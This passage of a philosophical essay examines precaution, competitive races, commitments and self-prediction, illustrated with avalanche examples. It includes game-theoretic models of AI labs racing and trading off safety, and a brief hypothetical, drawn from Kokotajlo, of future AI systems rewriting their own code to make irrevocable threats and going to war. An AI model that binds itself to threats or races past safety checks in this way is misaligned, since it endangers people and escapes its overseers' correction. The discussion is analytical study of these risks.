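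Whether the release claim or the added-need claim holds depends on what a precaution protects against. A precaution against one's own mistakes, such as checking one's own work or bags, becomes less valuable if somebody else is likely to cause the same disaster. Keeping away from the danger, as a skier does by staying off the slope, or blocking it at the door also protects against other people's mistakes, so it becomes more valuable if they are careless.

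### Does caution hand the prize to the careless?

The selection claim is about contests in which caution slows competitors down and the fastest wins, unlike the airline model, which has no winner. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an online post whose title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, applies the claim to AI companies. Its argument has four premises: more capable labs improve faster than less capable ones; cautious labs develop more slowly than reckless ones; reckless labs are more likely to kill everyone; and, without a strong push for regulation, cautious labs will adopt more of the safety measures that outside researchers recommend. If these hold, better safety research would slow down the cautious labs and leave the reckless ones in the lead.

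This could happen, but whether it does depends on the numbers. Imagine two rivals racing for a prize that only one can win. If the careful one wins, the chance of a disastrous accident is 10 per cent, and if the careless one wins, it is 40 per cent. They keep pace with each other and win equally often, so the total risk is 25 per cent. In general, if the careful rival wins with probability w and the accident risks are a and b, the total is

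wa + (1 − w)b

Now the careful rival follows some sound safety advice. This halves its own risk to 5 per cent but slows it down, so that it wins only 20 per cent of the time. Following the advice therefore raises the total risk to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 40 = 33 per cent.

But the careful rival may slow down less. Total risk falls below the original 25 per cent whenever w is more than 15/35, or about 43 per cent, so the careful rival can give up a little of its chance of winning. If it can make the same improvement without losing any speed, total risk falls to 22.5 per cent. The selection claim therefore counts only against precautions that slow the careful rival substantially in a close race.

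The calculation also keeps the careless rival's risk fixed at 40 per cent, which may be wrong. A rival that cut corners under pressure may cut fewer once it is comfortably ahead. If its risk drops to 30 per cent, the total is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25 per cent, the same as at the start, and any further drop makes the careful rival's restraint worthwhile. Whether restraint is worthwhile therefore depends largely on whether the rival is reckless by temperament or because somebody is close behind.

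The post defends its fourth premise partly by saying that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing research. If these labs are reckless because of pressure, they might become more careful if they were ahead. But with three or more labs in the race, a reckless leader whose cautious rival drops back may still have another reckless lab close behind, so the pressure might remain.

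Several of the post's own caveats also fit the formula. If business customers prefer safer labs, or if accidents keep setting reckless labs back, w falls less. If even the worst labs adopt some of the research, b falls. The author answers each caveat and still thinks the danger is real, but recommends spending more on lobbying and policy so that the same standards bind everyone, ideally without cutting research budgets. The author does not conclude that safety research should stop. This recommendation seems right even if all four premises are true. The premises show that voluntary advice may be a bad substitute for rules, and people who want to ignore the advice rarely mention this.

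Another difficulty is that more than one rival can use the selection claim. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. It attributes what it calls the "Saviour's Trap" to rivals investing unequally in safety research and so facing unequal risks of building a system with the wrong aims. A developer who believes that his own system would be safer has a reason to get there first, but his rival may believe the same about his own. In the example above, both rivals could speed up to save the world from each other, though at most one would be right that his system was the safer one.

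### A race in which everyone skimps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) lets competitors choose their risks, which the selection calculation takes as given. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

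A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing countries and uses a similar quantity, the size of the winner's advantage. When that advantage is small, neither country has much reason to risk a disaster for it.

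How careful will the teams be? Start with the case where nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own. Suppose there are n teams, all at the same safety level s, and one of them considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting someone else win is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. On the other hand, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which gives

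s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, s is a half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it does so 80 per cent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five still cause a disaster 60 per cent of the time. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more and skimping on safety gains less.

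The model also shows how a sensible team should respond to a reckless rival. Take two teams with μ = 1, one of which takes no precautions, so its victory would certainly be a disaster. The other team's chance of winning at safety level s is (1 − s)²/2, and its chance of winning safely is s(1 − s)²/2, which is highest when s is one third. Against a rival at the equilibrium level of a half, the best level would have been a half. The rival's recklessness therefore justifies lowering the safety level from a half to a third, but not abandoning caution.

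In this extreme case, a team that cared only about preventing disaster would choose the same level, because the outcome is good only if that team wins safely. A completely safe team would never win, and if the team copied its rival, whoever won would cause a disaster. Even the best choice gives only about a 7 per cent chance of a good outcome, so the team has strong reason to look for a way out of the race.

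Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing teams' capabilities raises the risk of disaster. In the example of two teams with full enmity, the risk is 50 per cent if nobody knows any capabilities, and two thirds if each team knows its own or if everyone knows everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second, and its safety level is the gap between them divided by e, the level of enmity. A team with a large lead can therefore be careful and still stay ahead. This supports the idea that a reckless leader may become more careful when its rival falls behind, at least if competition made it reckless.

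### When rivals can watch and respond

In that model each team chooses its safety level only once, but real competitors can slow down, see what happens and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continuously choose a speed between 0 and 1, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed speed g. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Racing" means going at full speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with what is safe.

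A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. If a firm paces while its rival races, it gives up more, (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh use these two amounts as thresholds and compare them with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety line as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

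If the hazard is below the lower threshold, the firms cannot sustain pacing even though they can watch each other. If it is between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it is above the upper threshold, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. The danger comes from the most advanced system, so the leader can reduce it alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

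As in the airline example, the prediction matters in a middle region but not elsewhere. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing again. If the rival always races, this is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profits, against 0.3448 for racing at once, so racing at once is better by only about 1.5 per cent. Under the pacing strategy, the rival would also slow down after catching up, and the leader's initial slowdown would lead to permanent safety.

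So a firm needs to predict what its rival will do after the firm slows down, and the rival's behaviour so far may be poor evidence of that. A firm that has only seen its rival race against a racing opponent hasn't seen how it responds to restraint. The rival might still keep racing whatever the firm does, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) includes this possibility as a "crazy" rival who never stops, in a model where stopping is irreversible. A firm that stops beside such a rival faces the same rate of disaster and also loses its own growth, so it would have done better for itself by continuing to race.

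Secrecy makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival responds, and in the middle range of risk, firms can keep pacing only if that delay is short enough. The finding that information is dangerous applies to teams that choose only once, which can use information about each other only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Firms that keep choosing can also use it to reward restraint and respond to cheating.

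All the firms in these models are selfish by assumption. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm a disaster does to everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise treats the risk a developer imposes on others as a separate part of the pressure to race, alongside impatience and the contest itself. An argument that careless rivals make racing the best response therefore shows at most that racing is best for the firm that races.

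### Racing to commit first

People can race to make threats and promises as well as products. It is wise to think before making an irrevocable commitment, but someone may object that others won't, and that whoever commits first gets their way. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes where this can lead.

Kokotajlo's main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other can only swerve or crash, so the first to do it wins. Kokotajlo uses "consequentialists" narrowly to mean agents who look only at the expected results of their choices and don't care whether someone created those choices by bullying them. He says such agents are both bullies and cowards, because they make threats whenever they expect the threats to work and give in to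 threats from others. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the others have committed to, so two of them may throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

Fearing a hasty opponent can mean believing that he has already committed or that he is about to. Suppose that a driver who swerves loses 1 and the other gains 1, that each loses 10 in a crash, and that both get 0 if neither commits. Let k be the chance that the other driver has already thrown out his steering wheel where nobody can see it. Throwing out mine is worth (1 − k) − 10k on average. If I keep it, I can swerve when I find out, which is worth −k on average. Throwing it out is better only if k is below 10 per cent, so believing that the other driver has already committed is a reason to keep my wheel. Drivers race to commit when each believes that the other hasn't committed yet, will do so soon, and will look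 at him first. A driver who isn't sure which belief is true can easily cause the crash he fears.

Kokotajlo worries about future AI systems, which might bind themselves simply by changing their own code. He imagines two that both resolve to punish bullies severely. They use different formulas for dividing the gains from a bargain fairly, one by John Nash and the other by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

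Kokotajlo argues that even such clever systems might make stupid commitments, because the pressure is to commit early, before they are wise enough to see what is wrong with the commitment. All of them would gain if everyone waited, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. He answers the objection that people seldom carry out costly threats by saying that people can't easily bind themselves and usually have a reputation to consider. He introduced these as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and the argument depends heavily on how many agents fit his narrow definition.

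Readers of the post suggested ways out, such as refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two people have $10 to share, or get nothing if they can't agree. I think $5 each is fair, but you have committed yourself to taking at least $6. If I accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, you get slightly less on average than the $5 you would get from an even split. I get about $3.33 on average, instead of the $4 I could have had by giving in, but anyone who knows how I behave has no reason to make the demand.

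The weakness of this reply is the phrase "anyone who knows how I behave". You may have committed before you learned anything about me, or you may believe that $6 is your fair share and that I am the bully for refusing. Either way, a deal that would have benefited us both will fail slightly more than one time in six. That is a loss, but a far smaller one than a war. A commitment to measured resistance is much less dangerous than a commitment to ruin everyone if provoked, even when both rest on the same mistake about the other side.

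Another suggestion is to wear a blindfold. If a driver can't see whether his opponent still has a steering wheel, the opponent has no reason to throw it away. But the blindfolded driver has to guess what his opponent will do, so he has in effect made a commitment of his own. If both drivers guess that the other will swerve, they still crash.

Commitments can also help players cooperate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that in a prisoner's dilemma a one-sided, unconditional commitment will not produce cooperation, because the other player does best by exploiting it. If each commits to cooperate on condition that the other does, mutual cooperation can be stable. Goodin's willing porter is in this position, since he will lift as soon as his colleague does. In practice, the players may have to reveal their commitments, or even the code they run on, before anyone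 can rely on those commitments. Even players who can read each other's code may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, a problem that *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses.

A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that leaves everyone better off however the game goes. The players agree to replace the game with another of the same structure, in which each outcome is better for both than the corresponding outcome of the old one. They don't have to agree on who should give way or reveal what they expect of each other. In a version of chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), for example, one of the new outcomes has the second player concede and the first pay him 3 units. The payment turns payoffs of 8 and 0 into 5 and 3. The players can be as stubborn as before, but their stubbornness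 does less damage. However, they have to make the agreement together, and it has to bind them before they play, so it can't help two drivers who have already thrown out their steering wheels.

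## Should you predict your own lapses?

The players in these models have to guess what others will do, but they always know what they will do themselves, so a driver who decides to swerve does. Real people are less reliable. Anyone who predicts that others will be reckless is also one of the "others" when those people make their own predictions, and most of those people think they are careful too.

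Suppose each of the four parties at the trailhead expects to stay off the bowl but expects the other three to ski it. These predictions can't all be right. If all four parties ski the bowl, each was wrong about itself, and if none do, all twelve of their predictions about each other were wrong. One party might really be the exception it thinks it is, but the other three believe the same about themselves.

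Each party knows things about itself that the others don't, such as what it plans to do and how it behaved last time. This would justify a more favorable prediction about itself if people used such knowledge well. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do, but if all four parties end up on the slope, they can't all be using it well.

### A plan to turn back

Suppose that a skier has two plans for a morning when she expects to meet bad signs, such as cracks shooting out from her skis. She can start up a steep slope and turn back when the signs appear, or she can spend the morning on a gentle slope. The steep slope is worth 10 to her if she turns back and, on average, −100 if she doesn't. The gentle slope is worth 5. If p is the chance that she fails to turn back, the steep slope is worth

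10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

which is more than 5 only if p is below 5/110, or about 4.5 per cent.

She puts her own chance of failing at 2 per cent. Suppose there is also a record of people with the same training who made the same plan just as confidently, and that 30 per cent of them (an illustrative figure) carried on past the bad signs. She gives the two figures equal weight and gets 16 per cent.

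| Her chance of failing to turn back | Value of the steep slope | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (her own estimate) | 7.8 | Steep slope |
| 16% (half and half) | −7.6 | Gentle slope |
| 30% (the record) | −23 | Gentle slope |

Giving her own estimate half the weight is generous. If a hundred skiers each put their chance of failing at 2 per cent, they expect two failures between them, but there will be thirty if the record holds. Perhaps seventy of them would never carry on and thirty always would. She may well be one of the seventy, but the thirty are just as confident. The 30 per cent figure comes only from people as confident as she is, so she needs evidence about herself other than her confidence before she can move far from it.

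She also has much more to lose than to gain, since the steep slope is 5 better than the gentle one if she keeps to her plan and 105 worse if she doesn't. By contrast, someone who resolves to write a page every day can accept a 30 per cent chance of failing, because missing a page does little harm.

### Evidence about one's own judgement

The skier's record is evidence about how far she can trust herself, not about the snow. People find this kind of evidence easy to accept and hard to use. In *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2003) describes the difficulty from his own experience. He had read psychological studies which found that most people overrate themselves as drivers, as leaders and in many other ways. In some of these studies, participants who learned of this tendency agreed that others had inflated views of themselves, but insisted that their own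 were realistic or even too modest.

Elga considers several ways to avoid the conclusion that he overrates himself too. One is to say that the evidence is merely statistical and shows nothing about one person on one occasion. He replies with the example of a pilot who learns in mid-air that altimeters tend to read too high. The pilot has no special evidence against his own altimeter, but he should still lower his estimate of his altitude.

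Another objection is that people judge themselves by different standards. A cautious driver thinks she is excellent because she is safe, while a fast driver thinks he is excellent because he is decisive, and both may be right by their own standards. Elga accepts that this explains some of the findings, but people also overestimate how quickly they will recover from an illness, where everyone uses the same standard. Turning back is similar, since a skier who carries on past the bad signs has failed by her own standard.

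A second pilot works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Sitka, Alaska, and then learns that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair reasoning without the person noticing. In fact she doesn't have it, and her arithmetic is correct. Some philosophers, including David Christensen, argue that she should still become less confident. Others think she may stay fully confident because her instruments really do show that she has enough fuel. But a pilot whose reasoning had gone wrong would feel just as sure of her arithmetic, and could run out of fuel if she acted on it. Even if the second pilot is entitled to stay confident, she would be rash to fly on without checking again.

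Elga admits that his attempts to correct his view of himself didn't last. If he learned that people overestimate how long they spend in lifts, he would automatically lower his own estimate. But his opinion of his own abilities went back up as soon as he had to make dinner, write a paper or see a friend. He concludes that he has two states of mind, a reflective one that takes the evidence into account and an everyday one that doesn't. He thinks this is less unreasonable than the attitude of his friend Daria, who agreed that the evidence was against astrology but believed in it just as firmly, even while thinking about that evidence.

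The skier is likely to be in the reflective state when she reads the bulletin at home and in the everyday state when she stands above a slope of fresh snow, so she should choose between the slopes at home if she can. Elga mentions evidence that a flattering view of oneself makes people happier and more persistent. That may be a good reason to keep that view while writing a novel, but a skier who has seen warning signs doesn't need to be more persistent.

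### What one could do and what one will do

In her calculation, the skier treats her own future conduct as a fact to plan around, and many philosophers doubt that she is entitled to do this. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book but would never write the review if he accepted. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, hold that he ought to decline.

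Their view is called actualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), actualists judge an act by what would actually happen if the person did it, including what she would do afterwards. Possibilists say she ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action she can follow over the rest of her life, so they would say the professor should accept.

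If the skier is certain to carry on past the bad signs, her case has the same structure. Her best option is to go up and turn back, the second best is to take the gentle slope, and the worst is to go up and carry on. Actualists say she ought to take the gentle slope. Possibilists say she ought to go up, because she ought to go up and turn back, but she may die if she goes up and carries on.

Possibilists reply that people also have conditional duties. The skier's unconditional duty is to go up and turn back, but given that she won't turn back, she ought to stay on the gentle slope. This is a reasonable answer, though it means she should act on the conditional duty.

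The two sides disagree less about advice than about duty. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, agrees that a friend who knows the professor's habits should tell him to decline. Feldman thinks this advice is false, because the professor ought to accept, but that giving it is the best the friend can do. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, the adults should not tell him to turn right. An avalanche forecaster can therefore advise overconfident skiers to stay off a slope altogether, whichever side is correct about what the skiers ought to do.

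Actualism has its own awkward consequence, which is that people can apparently escape a duty by having a bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, simply because of his character. He could easily kill nobody on either day, but actualism implies that he ought to kill one today. This resembles the release claim, except that his excuse is his own recklessness.

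Jackson and Pargetter answer that what a person ought to do depends on which set of options we are asking about. The murderer ought to kill nobody if we ask about both days together, and the professor ought to accept and write if we ask about his whole course of action. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes them as saying that the professor can do everything he ought to do, because if he did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write. He would then have had no duty to decline. So a bad character never makes it impossible to act rightly. But critics object that the theory gives the professor two duties he cannot fulfil together and no way to choose between them.

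Possibilism can also be too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who will give his spare money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. If he plays video games instead, he will spend the money on more games. Since he could play tonight and still give tomorrow, possibilism permits him to play. It would also permit the skier to leave her turning-back rules vague, because she could turn back without any rules.

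Christopher Woodard defends the actualist answer with an example about self-interest rather than morality. Someone who is afraid of flying could buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but she knows that if she buys the ticket, she will stay at home. It is hard to believe that this has no bearing on whether she should buy it. Possibilists can reply, as before, that she has a conditional reason not to buy it, so either view leads her not to buy the ticket.

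The skier can use her calculation without settling this dispute or assuming that there is already a fact about what she would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution to the dispute for people who believe free choice requires an open future. A 16 per cent chance is enough to make the steep slope a bad choice, even if it is still open whether she will turn back.

### Lapses outside one's present control

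A case by Holly Smith shows that planning around one's own conduct can go badly wrong. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes, which is illegal there, and she is not going to accelerate. Given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, because changing lanes slowly disrupts traffic more. Given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she will accelerate in her own lane and hit the truck.

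Jones can change what she is doing now, so it is a mistake to treat it as fixed. She should consider everything she could do at this moment, and the best option is to stay in her lane without accelerating. This suggests a view that Douglas Portmore calls securitism, which lies between actualism and possibilism. Roughly, a person should plan around a lapse only if nothing she can reasonably decide or intend now would prevent it.

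If the professor would fail to write the review only because he would accept without intending to write it, and a sincere decision today would get it written, then he should make that decision and accept. He can't use his bad intention as a reason to decline, because he controls it. But if no decision he could make today would last until the deadline, he should decline.

Under securitism, the question for the skier is whether deciding firmly now to turn back would make her do so later. The record is useful because it covers people who had already decided to turn back. If their decisions were as firm as hers, such decisions fail 30 per cent of the time, and she should plan around that risk as she would around the weather. If most of the people who failed had never thought seriously about turning back, the record is much weaker evidence of what she would do.

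At the trailhead, a skier may be unable to guarantee that she will turn back at the top, but once she is there, she can turn back. Jacob Ross, who defends another version of this view, says that at every moment a person should do the best she can, taking as given only what she cannot control at that moment. So a skier who goes up despite predicting her own lapse still has to turn back when she sees the bad signs.

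### Good examples and good advice

Michael Smith's example of an angry squash player, borrowed from Gary Watson, illustrates the same point without probabilities. The player has just lost badly. A calm and reasonable person in his place would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if this player gets that close, he will lose his temper and hit his opponent, so a good adviser would tell him to leave the court without shaking hands.

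Michael Smith, in *Ethics and the A Priori*, distinguishes two ways of working out what someone has reason to do, and the distinction suits this case. On the example model, a person should do what an idealised version of herself would want to do in her own ideal circumstances. On the advice model, she should do what the idealised version would want her to do in her actual, less than ideal circumstances. Smith argues for the advice model. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, replies that the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that linking reasons to advice loses the connection with motivation that both models were meant to capture.

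This dispute is about what reasons are, and it doesn't change the practical lesson. People would do better to ask what an expert guide would tell them to do if she knew how often people like them fail to turn back than to ask, as they often do, what she would do herself. She might well go up the steep slope, because she would turn back if she needed to.

### Which record should she use?

The skier belongs to many groups, including skiers, women, people with avalanche training, people who read bulletins and people who once turned back in a storm. Each group has its own rate of failure, and she can choose one with a low rate. This is Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson, and it has no complete answer. If she gives the record half the weight, any group with a rate below about 7 per cent will make the steep slope look better.

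She can at least refuse to rely on distinctions that the people who failed would also have claimed. Training and confidence don't set her apart, because the people in the record had both. Elga gives a similar reply to the objection that studies of people overrating themselves used other kinds of people, mostly students. Psychologists have found the same tendency in very different groups, including managers, and in one survey 94 per cent of college professors said their work was above average.

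Her own history is better evidence, but how much better depends on why people fail. If seventy people in a hundred never carry on and thirty always do, then turning back once, in the same conditions, proves that she is one of the seventy. If everyone has a 30 per cent chance of failing each time, her past successes should not change her estimate. Between these extremes, she might count the group's record as ten earlier attempts of her own, three of them failures. She would then have to turn back 57 times in a row before her estimated chance of failing fell below 4.5 per cent. Few people have turned back at bad signs that often, and those who have may have learned to choose gentler slopes.

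Often there is no good record. Accident reports alone aren't enough, because they leave out the people who turned back. The skier may then have only a rough comparison with people she knows, and she shouldn't treat it as a measured rate.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists many methods that people call the outside view, and recommends that they stop using the term. He thinks the good reputation of reference class forecasting, the term's original meaning, has spread to methods that haven't earned it. The skier has used at least two of the methods he lists. She used reference class forecasting when she took 30 per cent from the record. When she averaged that with her own figure, she used what he calls foxy aggregation, in which people combine several methods and choose the weights by intuition. If she had no record and raised her estimate because people tend to overrate themselves,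 she would be using a third method, bias correction.

This criticism of the half-and-half step is fair, since nothing in the example justifies a weight of exactly one half. But the gentle slope is still the better choice whenever the record gets more than one eleventh of the weight. It is also the better choice if she averages the odds instead of the percentages, by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which gives a chance of about 8.6 per cent. The choice of record matters far more than the method of averaging. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post found the term useful and suggested the milder rule that people should say which method they mean. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his stronger recommendation.

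### Can a decision be a forecast?

Berislav Marušić and John Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, object to the calculation itself. They imagine someone who wants to run a marathon and has an 80 per cent chance of getting a place through a lottery. If she gets one and nothing outside her control stops her, she has an 80 per cent chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but she can't think about them in the same way, because only running is up to her.

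If someone deciding whether to go for a run predicted her own lapses, she would have to tell herself that she will run, though there is a 20 per cent chance that she won't. Marušić and Schwenkler find this incoherent. Her reasoning is supposed to settle whether she runs, whereas if she predicts whether a politician will enter an election, she is trying to discover a fact that doesn't depend on her reasoning. She can make her plan conditional on having a sound ankle, because an injury would give her a reason not to run, but not on still feeling like it, because simply wanting to stay in bed isn't a reason to skip the run.

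On this view, the skier who asks how likely she is to turn back avoids a decision that only she can make. She can still take the difficulty into account. Marušić and Schwenkler say a runner should consider whether the marathon is worth the effort and how best to keep her resolve, perhaps by joining a training group or watching *Chariots of Fire* the week before. They also accept that the evidence can prevent her from *knowing* that she will run, even if she rationally concludes that she will. They compare her to someone who has done a long sum correctly but often makes mistakes.

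The objection is right about the moment when the skier meets the bad signs. At that point, a 30 per cent chance that she will carry on is no reason to carry on, and she has to turn round. But at the trailhead she is still deciding whether to put herself in that position. Choosing the gentle slope is also up to her, and she takes responsibility for her weakness by choosing it.

Marušić and Schwenkler's advice also suits the marathon runner better than the skier. A runner who gives up mainly wastes her own money and effort, so it is reasonable for her to ask whether the attempt is worth it and then commit herself. If the skier gives up her plan to turn back, she may bury people who had no part in it. Someone lower down who asks whether she will turn back wants to know how safe he is, and he can't learn that from her sincere decision. She might say only that she will try. *Promising to Try*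 (2015) reports Marušić's reply to this kind of answer. If trying requires her to resist the temptation, she is still promising against the evidence, and if it doesn't, she has hardly committed herself to anything.

In the 3:16 AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić says there is something wrong with looking at people, including ourselves, as objects of prediction. This is a problem for the skier who treats the other three parties as predictable and himself as free. He may be right that his own decision is still open, but so are theirs, and he could try talking to them before assuming they will go.

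## Whether a warning binds someone who means to ignore it

Suppose the skier does talk to the other three parties, and they say they have read the avalanche bulletin and are going anyway. He says he is going too, because the bulletin is only advice and doesn't bind him. He is probably right that nobody will stop him. But a warning can bind people in other ways. It can alert them to a reason that applies whatever they want, it can be something they should follow instead of their own judgement, and it can change what they are to blame for if they ignore it. Deciding to ignore the bulletin doesn't stop it from binding him in any of these ways.

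### Reasons that don't depend on what he wants

Some advice applies only to people who want a particular result. If a forecaster recommends starting early to get the best snow, people who don't care about the best snow have no reason to start early. Her advice to stay off an avalanche-prone bowl rests partly on the danger to the skier himself, which he might say he doesn't mind. But it also rests on the danger to anyone below him, which his indifference doesn't reduce.

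Deciding to ignore a warning doesn't cancel the reason to follow it. If it did, nobody could ever act against a reason, because deciding to do so would already have cancelled it.

The reason comes from the danger rather than the bulletin. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander doubts that even a law creates a reason of its own. In *The Gap*, Alexander (1991) considers whether people could create such a reason by promising to obey the law. On one view he describes, a promise creates a moral reason only if the promised act would otherwise be morally indifferent, since nobody can acquire a duty to steal a dime by promising enough people to steal it. On that view, a skier who has promised his friends the first run of the day can't use the promise to justify endangering a stranger.

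The bulletin gives the skier evidence of danger. If the snow is in fact sound, that evidence is misleading, so a warning binds him in this sense only if it is true. He may therefore want to check the snow himself.

### When to follow advice instead of judging for oneself

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, proposed a test, the "normal justification thesis", for when people should follow someone else's directive instead of working out the answer themselves. The usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably act better on his own reasons by treating the first's directives as binding than by working from those reasons himself. *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) quotes the test from Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom*.

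Raz adds that an authoritative directive replaces the reasons behind it, which he calls pre-emption. A skier who follows the bulletin in this way doesn't weigh it against his own impression of the wind. If he did, he would count the wind twice, because the forecaster has already considered it. And if he is a much worse judge of snow than she is, he would often overrule her when she is right.

An example with invented figures can show who gains from following the bulletin. The forecaster advises against skiing the bowl on 100 days, of which 80 are dangerous and 20 are fine. Skiing it is worth 10 on a fine day and, on average, −100 on a dangerous one, and staying off is worth 0. Three skiers each recognise 16 of the 20 fine days, but they differ in how often they mistake a dangerous day for a fine one.

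| Skier | Dangerous days mistaken for fine ones | Total from judging for himself |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judge | 24 of 80 | 160 − 2,400 = −2,240 |
| Fair judge | 8 of 80 | 160 − 800 = −640 |
| Expert | 1 of 80 | 160 − 100 = 60 |

Anyone who simply follows the bulletin gets 0, so the poor judge gains most by following it and the fair judge gains less. In this sense, the worse someone judges risk, the more strongly a sound warning binds him. It still binds him if he refuses to listen, because the test is how well he would do if he tried to follow the bulletin.

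People who judge risk badly may also be bad at noticing it. This matters because, according to Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz also holds that people are justified in following a directive only if they can form reliable beliefs that the authority behind it is legitimate. Placani criticises Raz's account because of this condition. If people who judge risk badly can't tell that the forecaster knows better, the condition seems to release those who most need her advice from following it.

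It usually doesn't, because he can compare himself with the forecaster without being good at judging snow. He can find out that she studies reports from the whole region every day, while he looks at the snow only on Saturdays. He can also ask how people with his training have done when they went against such advice. He is able to find these things out even if he would rather not.

If the skier passes Raz's test, he should let the forecaster's advice settle the matter, but he doesn't thereby owe her obedience, since knowing more than someone doesn't entitle anyone to order him about. *A Few Words on Authority* quotes a distinction between a ruler who is "in authority", and so entitled to command, and an expert who is "an authority", and so worthy of belief though not infallible. The forecaster is only the second kind. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has extended pre-emption from action to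 belief, which suits a bulletin well. McMyler explains in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that Zagzebski begins with cases in which I trust someone else's way of reaching beliefs on a subject more than I trust my own.

### The expert who has found an exception

The expert in the table does slightly better by judging for herself. Suppose she digs a pit in the bowl that morning and finds that the wind has stripped away the weak layer. The forecaster wrote about a whole region and couldn't have known this. By Raz's test, the bulletin doesn't bind her about the weak layer, though it may still bind her on other matters, such as how much snow has fallen higher up. This seems right, since she would otherwise have to disregard the best evidence anyone has about that slope.

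But she needs to be an expert on this slope on this day, and people can easily mistake general expertise for that. On 17 February 2026, an avalanche near Castle Peak in California's Sierra Nevada killed nine of the 15 people on a guided trip. Forecasters had warned of high avalanche danger that morning. The guides' company said that all four guides taught avalanche safety, CBS News reported in *Officials probe possible criminal negligence after deadly avalanche near Lake Tahoe*. The company later published a preliminary report by Don Sharaf, an avalanche consultant. Gegan (2026), in *New Report Sheds Light on Leadup to Castle Peak Avalanche*, quotes Sharaf's view that the guides probably did not recognise that they were in an avalanche path. Trees hid the path, and he notes that navigating by a phone map in a blizzard can be impossible. The accident shows how an expert can lack the particular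 fact that would justify an exception, though one accident can't show how often experts go wrong.

The margin in the table is also small. If the expert misjudges two dangerous days as fine, rather than one, her total falls from 60 to −40, and she too should follow the bulletin.

### Alexander's gap

The forecaster knows that experts sometimes find real exceptions, and she must decide whether to mention them. Suppose ten people read her bulletins, nine of them fair judges and one an expert, and all ten do what she recommends. If she tells them to stay off the bowl, they all get 0. If she adds "unless you have good grounds for thinking it safe", they all judge for themselves. Over the 100 days, the expert then gains 60, but the other nine lose 5,760 between them. The forecaster should therefore leave the exception out, even though the expert does better by acting on it.

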